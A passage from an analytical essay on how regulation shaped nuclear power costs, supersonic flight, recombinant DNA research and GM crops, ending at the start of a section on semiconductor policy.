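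Chernobyl could have delayed the opening of nearly finished reactors. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributes the decline mainly to longer construction delays in democracies. This is plausible, but construction times in the United States had already been growing for nearly twenty years. A better test would use new orders and construction starts after 1986, or compare the progress of plants that were equally close to completion when the accident happened. The accident probably made it harder for governments to restart nuclear programmes, but it came too late to cause the original slowdown, at least in the United States. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as one factor among several.

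### France, South Korea and China

Nuclear construction costs have not risen everywhere, which suggests that rising costs are not an unavoidable result of building complicated reactors. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares construction costs in several countries. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since.

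France had many of the advantages that American reformers wanted. Ehrlich described European licensing as a "full push" approach that treated reactors as a mature and acceptable technology. French costs also rose, but much less than American costs, which fits the view that American regulation and politics were unusually expensive. Liu and colleagues blame the French increase on the decision, around the 1980s, to replace a proven American design with a national one. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite evidence that French costs fell when the same firm built the same model several times.

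Lang estimates that South Korea's costs fell by 33% with each doubling of world capacity from 1972 onwards. They fell by 12% with each doubling of South Korea's own capacity, which doubled more often. The Korean figures come from the utility and were not independently audited, and IFP notes that some experts doubt them.

China first imported foreign reactors while its own companies learned to make the simpler parts. From 2005 it began making reactor cores and other safety-critical components, and built about 30 reactors using only two domestic models. Some Chinese components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. State-owned companies could borrow cheaply and expect a stable price for their electricity, and centralised regulation kept the rules steady. Chinese builders usually take five or six years to build a reactor, while French and American builders take roughly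 twice as long.

Much of the early fall in Chinese costs therefore came from replacing expensive imports, which a country can do only once. The United States was already making its own reactors in the 1960s, so it could not save money this way. China's more relevant achievement was keeping costs stable for the next twenty years. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, China adopted more advanced safety features without a large increase in cost. This suggests that the number of safety requirements affects costs less than whether the requirements change during construction and whether builders can repeat a design often enough to get used to them.

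Liu and colleagues gathered Chinese costs from public sources, and caution that exchange rates and inflation make direct comparisons between countries unreliable. Trends within each country are more reliable, but independently verified figures for China and South Korea are scarce. China also differs from the United States in wages, state ownership and its fast-growing demand for electricity. Demand may be the most important difference, because it allowed builders to keep starting new plants. China is on course to overtake the United States in nuclear capacity by 2030. The long American halt therefore held back the use of nuclear power at home more than the capabilities of reactor builders elsewhere.

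### American reforms since 2024

The United States now aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, as Liu and colleagues note. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees for new types of reactor and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to work more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. At least one review has since finished ahead of schedule. In December 2025 the NRC completed its safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application rather than the 27 months originally scheduled.

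Faster licensing may not make reactors much cheaper. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, had a pre-approved design, an early site permit and a single licence to build and operate. These were among the main reforms Ehrlich assessed in 1979. The reactors' estimated cost still rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Regulation was partly responsible. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval, the NRC made the company redesign the containment building to withstand an aircraft strike. But workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina also placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in the industry's guidelines.

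Ehrlich estimated that all the reforms under discussion in 1979 would together cut the cost of a plant by about 9%. On a $25 billion project, that would save about $2.3 billion, roughly a fifth of Vogtle's overrun. The current reforms could achieve more if they also stop requirements from changing during construction and lead to repeated orders for one design. Their effect on building costs will take years to appear, because even at China's building speed, a large reactor begun at the end of 2026 would not open until about 2032.

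## Supersonic flight: a ban with several rival explanations

No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Many people blame the 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land. But supersonic airliners also burned far more fuel than ordinary jets, made more noise at airports and depended on government money, and all of these became serious problems within a few years of each other. Only two types of supersonic airliner ever carried passengers, so researchers can't compare many cases, as they could with the costs of more than a hundred American nuclear plants. The evidence comes instead from the order of events and from flights that one of the problems didn't affect.

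### Three state projects

Military jets were flying faster than sound by the early 1950s, and governments expected airliners to follow. In 1959 a British committee estimated that airlines might buy 150 to 500 supersonic airliners. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, under a treaty that made it very expensive for either to withdraw. President Kennedy announced an American project in 1963, which became the Boeing 2707, and the Soviet Union developed the Tupolev Tu-144. In *Make America Boom Again*, Dourado and Hammond (2016) argue for lifting the American ban, but they also criticise these projects, which they think owed more to national rivalry than to passenger demand.

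In 1964 American officials flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City, causing eight booms a day, to test how people would react to the noise. The booms broke 147 windows in downtown skyscrapers and led to thousands of damage claims, according to Daily Kos' *Concorde The Supersonic Flop* (2018), a popular account. Officials stopped the tests in July.

Congress ended funding for the 2707 in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The Senate voted 51 to 46 against the project, according to the website Knowen. SBS's *What ever happened to the promise of supersonic flight?* attributes the decision to cost overruns and concerns about noise. The ban came two years later, so it cannot have ended the American project. Hammond gives the same order of events in an essay for the Niskanen Center. However, public dislike of sonic booms contributed to both decisions, so it is easy to blame the ban for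 setbacks that this dislike had already caused.

Concorde first flew in 1969. Its development eventually cost more than six times the original estimate, according to Travel Radar's *The One and Only Concorde; Part Two* (2021). *Why Concorde Failed*, by the blogger controllabledelay, reports that 16 airlines placed early orders but most cancelled them. Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, before the ban took effect in April and the Arab oil embargo began in October. The oil shock therefore cannot explain those two cancellations, but the prospect of a ban might, because years of complaints about sonic booms had given airlines good reason to expect one.

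Concorde carried its first paying passengers in 1976, and only 14 of the aircraft entered service. According to Dourado and Hammond, the fleet made about 81,000 flights in 27 years, fewer than the world's airlines make in a day.

### A limit on speed instead of noise

An aircraft creates pressure waves that spread through the air at the speed of sound. When it flies faster than sound, it outruns these waves, and they pile up into shock waves. On the way down, the shock waves usually merge into two sudden changes in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom, like a crack of thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, so a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles could disturb people along most of its route.

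Engineers can weaken the boom by shaping a long, thin aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge. Pilots can sometimes keep the boom off the ground altogether by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves back upwards. This technique, known as Mach cutoff, depends on the weather, so the crew needs good information about the air below. (Mach 1 is the local speed of sound.)

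The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission, rather than limiting the strength of their sonic booms. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited, so the agency chose to prevent booms of any strength.

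The rule covered quiet aircraft as well as loud ones. Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, complains that it banned speed instead of noise. A company that could fly supersonically without a boom still could not have sold tickets for such a flight from New York to Los Angeles, because the FAA gave permission only for research and testing. By mid-2026 it had granted just four such permits, the first in 2003.

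### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation for the failure of supersonic airliners predicts something different about flights that the ban did not cover.

| Possible main cause | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| American ban | Good sales for ocean routes and in countries without a ban |
| Fuel and other costs per seat | Few profitable routes, even where supersonic flight was legal |
| Engine noise at airports | Trouble gaining access to airports, even for flights over water |
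| End of subsidy | Projects stopping when state money stopped, whatever the rules |

Ocean routes are the most useful test, because the ban still allowed Concorde to fly supersonically between New York and London and so cannot directly explain empty seats over the Atlantic. Boom Supersonic, which has an interest in showing that it can do better, reports that Concorde made a profit on only one route and often flew with three quarters of its seats empty.

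The ban may have raised costs indirectly, though, by reducing the number of routes airlines could fly with the aircraft. The United States has nearly seven domestic passenger flights for every international one. If a larger market had led manufacturers to build ten times as many Concordes, cumulative production would have doubled a little over three times. If each doubling cut the cost of building an aircraft by 20%, an illustrative rate, that cost would have fallen by about half. Airlines would also have spread the cost of spare parts and training over a larger fleet, but each aircraft would have burned just as much fuel.

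Lifting the overland ban alone would not have removed a second obstacle, airport noise. Engines suited to supersonic flight are loud because they push a small amount of air backwards very fast, while quiet modern engines push a larger amount more slowly. Noise complaints delayed Concorde's New York service until 1977. In 1978, the FAA announced that it would not approve any new supersonic aircraft that failed the airport noise limits for ordinary jets, and it repeated this position in 1994 and 2008.

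Subsidy explains why two of the projects got as far as they did. The 2707 ended when Congress stopped paying for it, while the treaty kept Concorde going even after British ministers regretted the cost. No private company paid to build a supersonic airliner in those years. Boeing could have continued with its own money after 1971 but didn't. Even without the 1973 ban, supersonic airliners would probably have needed continued government funding.

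### What a seat cost

Fuel is the easiest cost to compare. According to SBS, Concorde used 94 tonnes of fuel to cross the Atlantic, enough for a modern Boeing 787 to cross three times. The table assumes 100 seats on Concorde and 250 on the 787. It shows fuel costs at 10 cents a gallon, which planners assumed in the 1960s, and at one dollar a gallon, which the price exceeded after the oil crisis. Both prices come from Knowen.

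| One Atlantic crossing | Concorde | Boeing 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 94 tonnes | 31 tonnes |
| Fuel per seat | 310 gallons | 41 gallons |
| Fuel cost per seat at 10 cents a gallon | $31 | $4 |
| Fuel cost per seat at $1 a gallon | $310 | $41 |

Concorde therefore used about seven and a half times as much fuel per seat as the 787. The difference was smaller in the 1970s and grew as ordinary jets became more efficient while Concorde's design stayed the same. The table also shows why the oil shock hurt supersonic flight more than ordinary flight. The same rise in the fuel price added $279 to the cost of a Concorde seat and would have added only $37 to the cost of a 787 seat.

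Boom Supersonic puts Concorde's return fare between New York and London at about $20,000 in 2016 dollars and attributes it mainly to poor fuel economy. Fuel alone does not seem to explain a fare that high. At $2 a gallon, fuel for a return trip would cost about $1,240 per passenger on a full aircraft, or about $5,000 if it were a quarter full. Maintenance probably accounted for much of the rest, since Concorde needed 18 hours of it per flight hour, according to controllabledelay, and only two airlines shared the cost of supporting the fleet. Airlines could also charge more because the flight took half the usual time. The ban could account for part of the high fare, since a larger market might have reduced maintenance costs, but it did not affect how much fuel Concorde burned.

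### The Soviet airliner

The American ban did not apply to the Tu-144, which flew a domestic Soviet route over land. The aircraft first flew in 1968, a few months before Concorde, and began carrying mail in 1975 and passengers in November 1977. In May 1978 one crashed on a test flight, killing two of the crew, and passenger service ended nine days later. Dourado and Hammond count 55 scheduled passenger flights in seven months, or about two a week. The Soviet government cancelled the programme in 1983, after Tupolev had built 16 aircraft.

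The Soviet Tu-144 failed even though the government paid for it and it could legally fly over land, so a supersonic airliner could fail without an American ban. But the Tu-144 was unusually unreliable, and one crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. A better aircraft might have done well on the same route. The Soviet state also set air fares, so passenger numbers are weak evidence of what American business travellers would have paid to cross their country in half the time.

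The ban applied only to civil flights, so military aircraft provide another check on its effect. The SR-71 Blackbird, a 1960s spy plane, still holds the speed record for a crewed jet, which it set in 1976. Dourado and Hammond treat this as a sign that supersonic aviation has stagnated. But the ban cannot directly explain why air forces stopped building faster aircraft, so high costs and limited usefulness must have slowed progress at the frontier too.

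### Did the ban block quieter aircraft?

The stronger case against the ban concerns what companies might have built after Concorde. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, Dourado argues that airliners kept getting faster until the ban and have since slowed down. Today's airliners cruise more slowly than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, but this also means ordinary airliners had stopped getting faster 15 years before the ban. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and only heavily subsidised aircraft flew faster than that, so the earlier trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without the ban.

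Dourado and Hammond's argument about business jets is more convincing. They think companies should have started with small, quiet aircraft for rich customers, then used the experience and profits to develop larger and cheaper ones. The ban closed off this market because only a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft are over water, according to the business jet maker Gulfstream. In a survey they cite, most business jet operators put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero with the ban in place and 50% without it.

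The market studies they collect forecast sales ranging from 180 aircraft over ten years to 600 over twenty. Several came from companies that hoped to build the aircraft, but a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, also expected at least 200 sales over ten years. Whether that would be enough depends on the cost of development. If a new jet cost $5 billion to develop, a manufacturer that sold 200 would need to recover $25 million on each, on top of the cost of building it. With 600 sales, it would need to recover about $8 million on each.

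Those who think the market was too small point to the lack of interest from large manufacturers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, NASA worked with industry on a new supersonic airliner in the 1990s. Boeing concluded that the aircraft would have to be as quiet and economical as the best ordinary airliner, which it considered impossible, and NASA ended the programme in 1998. Dourado and Hammond reply that large companies often neglect risky new products in favour of small improvements to existing ones, and that start-ups could not challenge them while the ban closed the easiest market. This is plausible, but they do not address Boeing's objection about costs, which would apply to a large airliner even without the ban.

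The state of the technology limits how much delay the ban could have caused. At about the time NASA's programme ended, engineers at Lockheed Martin reported that new computer programs let them design an aircraft with a much weaker boom, provided it was not very large. Before then, a noise limit strict enough to satisfy the people of Oklahoma City would probably have kept supersonic airliners off most overland routes anyway. A noise limit might have encouraged companies to develop quiet designs sooner, but the design tools of the 1970s were poor.

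On this reasoning, the extra delay from limiting speed instead of noise began around 2000. If a company had started then and taken ten years to develop a quiet supersonic business jet, the jet could have entered service in about 2010, and the delay would now be at least 16 years. If the market was too small to pay for the jet, the delay would be zero. Existing evidence does not narrow this range much. The delay was probably much smaller for large airliners, since fuel costs and airport noise would have held them back even if the FAA had allowed supersonic flight over land.

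### Replacing the ban

The United States is now moving to lift the ban. In February 2025, Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, used Mach cutoff to fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, with a deadline of 3 December according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline. A similar bill had passed the House of Representatives in March but was still awaiting a Senate vote in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026).

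The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. Airlines could fly supersonically over land if they showed the FAA that the pressure change at the ground would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one twenty-thousandth of normal air pressure. The FAA based this figure on measurements of Mach cutoff flights and of faint, distant booms from Concorde. Successful Mach cutoff leaves only a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise. Dourado and Hammond had suggested a much looser daytime limit of 85 to 90 decibels, similar to a lawnmower.

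The strict limit would still exclude some of the quieter designs that critics of the 1973 rule wanted to allow. NASA shaped its X-59 test aircraft to soften the boom. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later. The FAA wants more research before it allows even soft booms above the proposed limit, and the international standard for such aircraft is not due before 2031.

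Until then, airlines would probably have to rely on Mach cutoff over land, which saves less time than full supersonic speed. Boom Supersonic's *Breaking the sound barrier again* estimates that a flight from Los Angeles to Washington would take 3 hours 15 minutes instead of 4 hours 35 minutes.

Manufacturers also need a new rule on airport noise before the FAA can approve their aircraft in the normal way. The agency planned to propose one by the end of 2026, and Trump's order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. Public comments on the overland proposal closed on 17 August, and the FAA had apparently not issued a final rule by late November. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) predicts close legal scrutiny of any final rule, with environmental groups already signalling opposition.

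If the ban was the binding constraint, new aircraft should follow its repeal. The FAA assumes that five operators will seek approval in the third year after the rule takes effect. The most prominent candidate is Boom's planned airliner, Overture, but the chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said in October 2026 that it would not be ready in 2029 as planned (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). In November, Boom ran the core of its new engine for the first time. The company will also use this core in gas turbines that power AI data centres (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). Some observers doubt that Boom will finish the airliner now that it has turned to making turbines.

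Even a successful Overture would be weak evidence that the ban had been the main obstacle, because Boom began the project while the ban was in force. If Overture made most of its money on ocean routes, better engines and materials would be a more likely explanation for its success than the repeal. It would be much stronger evidence if companies that had stayed out of the market until the rules changed designed new supersonic business jets for overland routes. Such jets could take a decade to develop, so the first signs would be deposits from buyers and applications for FAA approval. If neither appears by the mid-2030s, even with workable airport noise rules, the ban probably was not what kept supersonic business jets off the market.

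## Genetic engineering: a short moratorium and long-lasting crop rules

Genetic engineering has faced both short restrictions and long-lasting ones like the American ban on supersonic flight over land, which has lasted for more than fifty years. From 1974 until about 1981, American biologists worked under tight limits on joining DNA from different organisms. European governments stopped approving crops made with the same technique in 1998, and European farmers still grow almost none.

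### The pause and the guidelines

In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed how to splice DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The result is called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance.

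In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any harm.

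The pause lasted seven months, and Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that he knew of no breach. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work should go ahead under containment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, ranging from little more than laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to airlocks and showers. For riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from very dangerous germs.

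Asilomar was stricter than the pause for some biologists. It recommended that anyone cloning unsorted fragments of mammalian DNA use weakened bacteria, which other scientists were still developing. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) describes a two-year moratorium on all recombinant DNA research. The scientists agreed to much less than that in 1974 and 1975, but the description may be close to the truth for mammalian DNA.

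The NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), the guidelines bound only scientists with NIH grants, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none.

Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regrets that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines included no procedure for changing them. Officials also had to prepare an environmental impact statement, fight two lawsuits and respond to twelve bills in Congress, so the rules stayed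 "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Once the NIH had a procedure for revision, it loosened the rules quickly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists call for a pause on two kinds of experiment |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar meeting replaces the pause with containment |
| June 1976 | The NIH issues its guidelines |
| January 1979 | The first revision exempts many experiments and eases the rules for others |
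| January 1980 | The NIH eases containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| July 1981 | The NIH exempts work with K-12 |

### How much time the rules cost

In a foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimated that Asilomar and the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines had together set the research back by two or three years at most. Walters had served three terms on the committee and approved of the rules. He gave no calculation, but the dates allow a rough check.

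Suppose the cloning of mammalian DNA stopped completely for the 16 months between Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines, then ran at half speed for the 30 months until the first revision. The formula (1 − r)T gives a delay of 16 months for the first period and 15 for the second, or about 2.6 years in total. Both assumptions are probably pessimistic, since some of this work continued. Biologists who moved genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature could work in an ordinary laboratory under the Asilomar recommendations, and probably lost very little time.

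The field still made useful progress during the pause. Stern describes how Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam at Harvard developed a way to read DNA sequences about ten times faster, and how chemists learned to build artificial genes. Biologists needed both techniques to make full use of recombinant DNA. These rough estimates are hard to improve because no leading country could serve as a comparison. Walters notes that other industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules at about the same time.

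One breach of the guidelines gives a more direct measure of the delay they caused, though only for a single experiment. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich at UCSF cloned the rat gene for insulin, the hormone that many diabetics inject, using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. He apparently didn't understand the difference. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich confirmed the result on 2 March, destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and started again with another plasmid after its certification on 18 April. The team finished about three weeks later, so the rule delayed it by roughly ten weeks. This figure is uncertain because, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), some people came to suspect that the second experiment had not happened as the team described.

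### The race for human insulin

At the time, diabetics used insulin from cattle and pigs. Three groups set out to make bacteria produce the human version: Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard, two laboratories at UCSF, and Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976. The university groups copied natural genes, which could also teach them how cells control genes. Genentech hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the gene from its chemical units.

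The guidelines required the highest level of containment for cloning natural human DNA, because it might contain unknown viral sequences. Hardly any site except military germ-warfare laboratories could provide that containment. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, whose sequences the chemists had chosen themselves. Yi recounts that Arthur Riggs, one of Genentech's partners at City of Hope, told an interviewer that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

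By the summer of 1978 Gilbert's group had made bacteria produce rat insulin. To repeat this with human DNA, the group spent a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Ullrich went to a French laboratory owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, because the French rules were slightly looser. Contamination of materials during preparation or travel helped ruin both attempts. Genentech did its cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. It produced human insulin in bacteria on 24 August 1978 and announced the result on 6 September.

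Yi argues that another group might have won if Asilomar had never happened. That is plausible, but the rules probably affected who won more than when. Gilbert's Harvard group had only just got its method to work with rat DNA when Genentech succeeded. If the group had been free to start with human DNA, it might have been first by a few months, but Stern thinks it would still have been much further than Genentech from a product a company could sell.

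The rules were also unusually easy to avoid for insulin. Gilbert told The Harvard Crimson in November 1978 that Genentech's approach was practical only for small genes. Anyone who wanted bacteria to make a large human protein still needed natural DNA, and the guidelines probably delayed that work longer.

Doctors first tested the new insulin on 17 volunteers in London in July 1980, according to *100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin*. The FDA approved it in October 1982 after a five-month review, when its average for new drugs was 30.5 months. One of the reviewers, writing for the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), recalls being ready after four months, but a supervisor worried that such a quick decision would look rushed. Long experience with animal insulin made the review easier. The drug reached the market about nine years after the first gene-splicing experiments, despite the pause and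 the guidelines.

### Crops in the United States and Europe

The 1976 guidelines also barred scientists from deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment, which ruled out field trials of crops. American officials began to permit trials in the 1980s. In 1986 the government decided to regulate genetically modified (GM) crops under existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. The European Community instead passed a separate law in 1990 that covered organisms based on how scientists had made them.

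American farmers began planting GM maize, soybeans and cotton on a large scale in 1996. Europe approved several crops too, but after October 1998 it approved no more for over five years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union (EU) had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that it had caused undue delay.

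The EU then resumed approving GM crops for import but approved almost none for planting. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to opt out of growing GM crops, and seventeen soon did so for their whole territory. In 2019 American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, while European farmers planted little more than 100,000, nearly all in Spain.

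The gap in planted area overstates the rules' effect. Spanish farmers can legally grow the insect-resistant maize and have planted it on roughly a third of their maize land, mostly where the insect is a serious pest. Farmers further north have less use for it. Europe also grows few soybeans and little cotton, two of the three main American GM crops. Without the restrictions, European farmers would certainly have planted far more GM crops, but probably on a much smaller share of their land than American farmers did.

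Approval times are even harder to compare. *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) reports a mean of 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015, and 2,467 days in the United States between 1998 and 2015. The US process looks slower partly because the US figure includes the years of field trials. Most of the EU approvals allowed only import, so a company could wait almost five years and still not be allowed to sell seed to European farmers.

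Approval is expensive as well. In a 2011 survey for the industry, the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. The process took 13 years. A large seed company can recover the cost from maize or soybeans, but a university with an improved cassava or cabbage usually can't.

Research in Europe shrank during the halt. Requests for field trials fell by about three quarters after 1998, and in a 2003 survey by the European Commission's research centre, 61% of private companies and institutes said they had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. In the United States, officials permitted about 1,200 field trial releases in 2002 and around 800 a year after that. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, and Monsanto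 gave up most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe in 2013.

As with the American limits on stem cell funding, some of the work Europe lost continued abroad. European farmers also feed their animals large quantities of imported GM soya. Europe's rules have delayed the planting of most GM crops there by nearly three decades so far. They delayed the world's frontier by much less, since the companies that developed the main crops could sell them in North and South America.

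### Golden Rice

The best-known estimate of harm from delay concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The inventors announced the rice in 2000. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because the rice was not available.

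Wesseler and Zilberman also asked why a government would refuse something so useful. When a decision is hard to reverse and better information may arrive later, it can be sensible to wait until the expected benefits exceed the costs by a wide margin. Using health benefits from earlier studies, they calculated that the costs must have seemed to the Indian government to be at least $199 million a year for waiting to make sense. This figure reflects how much weight the government must have given to the risks and the opposition, though it is sometimes mistaken for the yearly loss from delay.

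The main objection is that the rice was not ready. The first version contained very little beta-carotene. A second, in 2005, contained up to 23 times as much, but breeders still had to cross it into varieties that local farmers would grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that one leading line yielded less than ordinary varieties in Philippine trials. Indian breeders who used the same line got stunted plants with pale leaves. In 2017 they found that the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes. The developers had to switch to another line.

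If technical problems alone would have kept the rice out of Indian fields for eight of the ten years, the loss due to policy falls from 1.4 million life years to about 280,000. Nobody knows the right number of years to subtract, because regulation slowed the technical work too. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, has complained that the team needed permits for trials that conventional breeders could run freely. Each approval covers a single insertion of DNA, so developers have to commit to one line early, and a bad choice can delay them by years.

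The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in July 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024. This later delay is much easier to attribute to policy, because the developers already had a line that worked. The 2026 review *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* says the failures of other GM products were also due to a mix of biological, commercial and regulatory causes, and in some cases to public rejection.

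### Europe relaxes its rules for gene editing

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding any from another species. The most popular tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the existing GM law, even if conventional breeding could have produced the same change.

The Parliament and the member states agreed on a new law in December 2025 and adopted it on 17 June 2026, after more than eight years of negotiations, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). The Parliament's announcement, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, says the law divides edited plants into two groups. Officials will treat a plant like any other crop once they have verified that it has only a few changes, of a kind that conventional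 breeding could produce. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the strict rules, as do all plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides.

The law applies two years after it enters into force, so farmers must wait until 2028, about ten years after the court ruling. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route. Opponents think the law goes too far, and a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

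### Why the crop rules lasted longer

The laboratory rules were easier to change than Europe's crop rules because a single agency controlled them. The NIH director could revise the guidelines after taking advice and public comments, and most of the people they covered depended on NIH money. Approving a crop in Europe required the support of many governments, several of which had promised voters they would resist.

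Evidence about risk also had much more effect on laboratory rules than on European crop rules. The scientists at Asilomar had said from the start that precautions should change as knowledge improved, and the case for strict rules weakened once experts agreed that K-12 was harmless. Even so, the guidelines had no procedure for revision, so they stayed in place for two years after their writers wanted to change them. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research on GM crops by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that the crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Europe approved few for planting afterwards, partly because many opponents objected to corporate control of seeds or to industrial farming, and safety studies could not resolve those objections.

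Diabetics and their doctors could see the benefit of human insulin, while the first GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, and shoppers noticed no difference. European patients accepted insulin from modified bacteria in the same years that European shoppers avoided modified food, so a general dislike of genetic engineering cannot explain the crop rules. The 2026 law fits this pattern, since it eases the rules for drought-tolerant or disease-resistant plants but not for the herbicide-tolerant crops that made GM farming unpopular.

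Competition also put more pressure on the laboratory rules than on the crop rules. An American university that followed the laboratory rules could lose a discovery and a patent to a rival within months. European governments could keep GM seeds out of their own fields and still import cheap GM feed, so most voters lost little from the restriction. All of these differences would make the laboratory rules end sooner than the crop rules, so two cases can't show which difference mattered most.

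Heritable human gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that children inherit the change, has faced an even longer-lasting bar. By 1997, as Cook-Deegan describes, Germany had made it a crime, Britain would not license it, and the NIH committee would "not at present entertain" proposals for it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Better safety data might not end the bar, because many people object to altering future generations at all. Patients also exert little pressure to lift it, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. The bar has clearly limited use, but its effect on when a safe method will be developed is unknown, because scientists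 can still edit animal embryos and, in some countries, human embryos that they do not implant.

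## Semiconductors: military purchases, shared patents and subsidies

Governments have held back nuclear reactors, supersonic airliners and genetically modified crops, but for most of the computer chip's history they have tried to speed up its development or attract its factories. These two aims are easy to confuse. An early order for a product that nobody else wants might advance the technology for everyone, while a subsidy that moves a factory from one country to another can transform a local economy without making chips better or cheaper any sooner.

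### Who paid for the inventions

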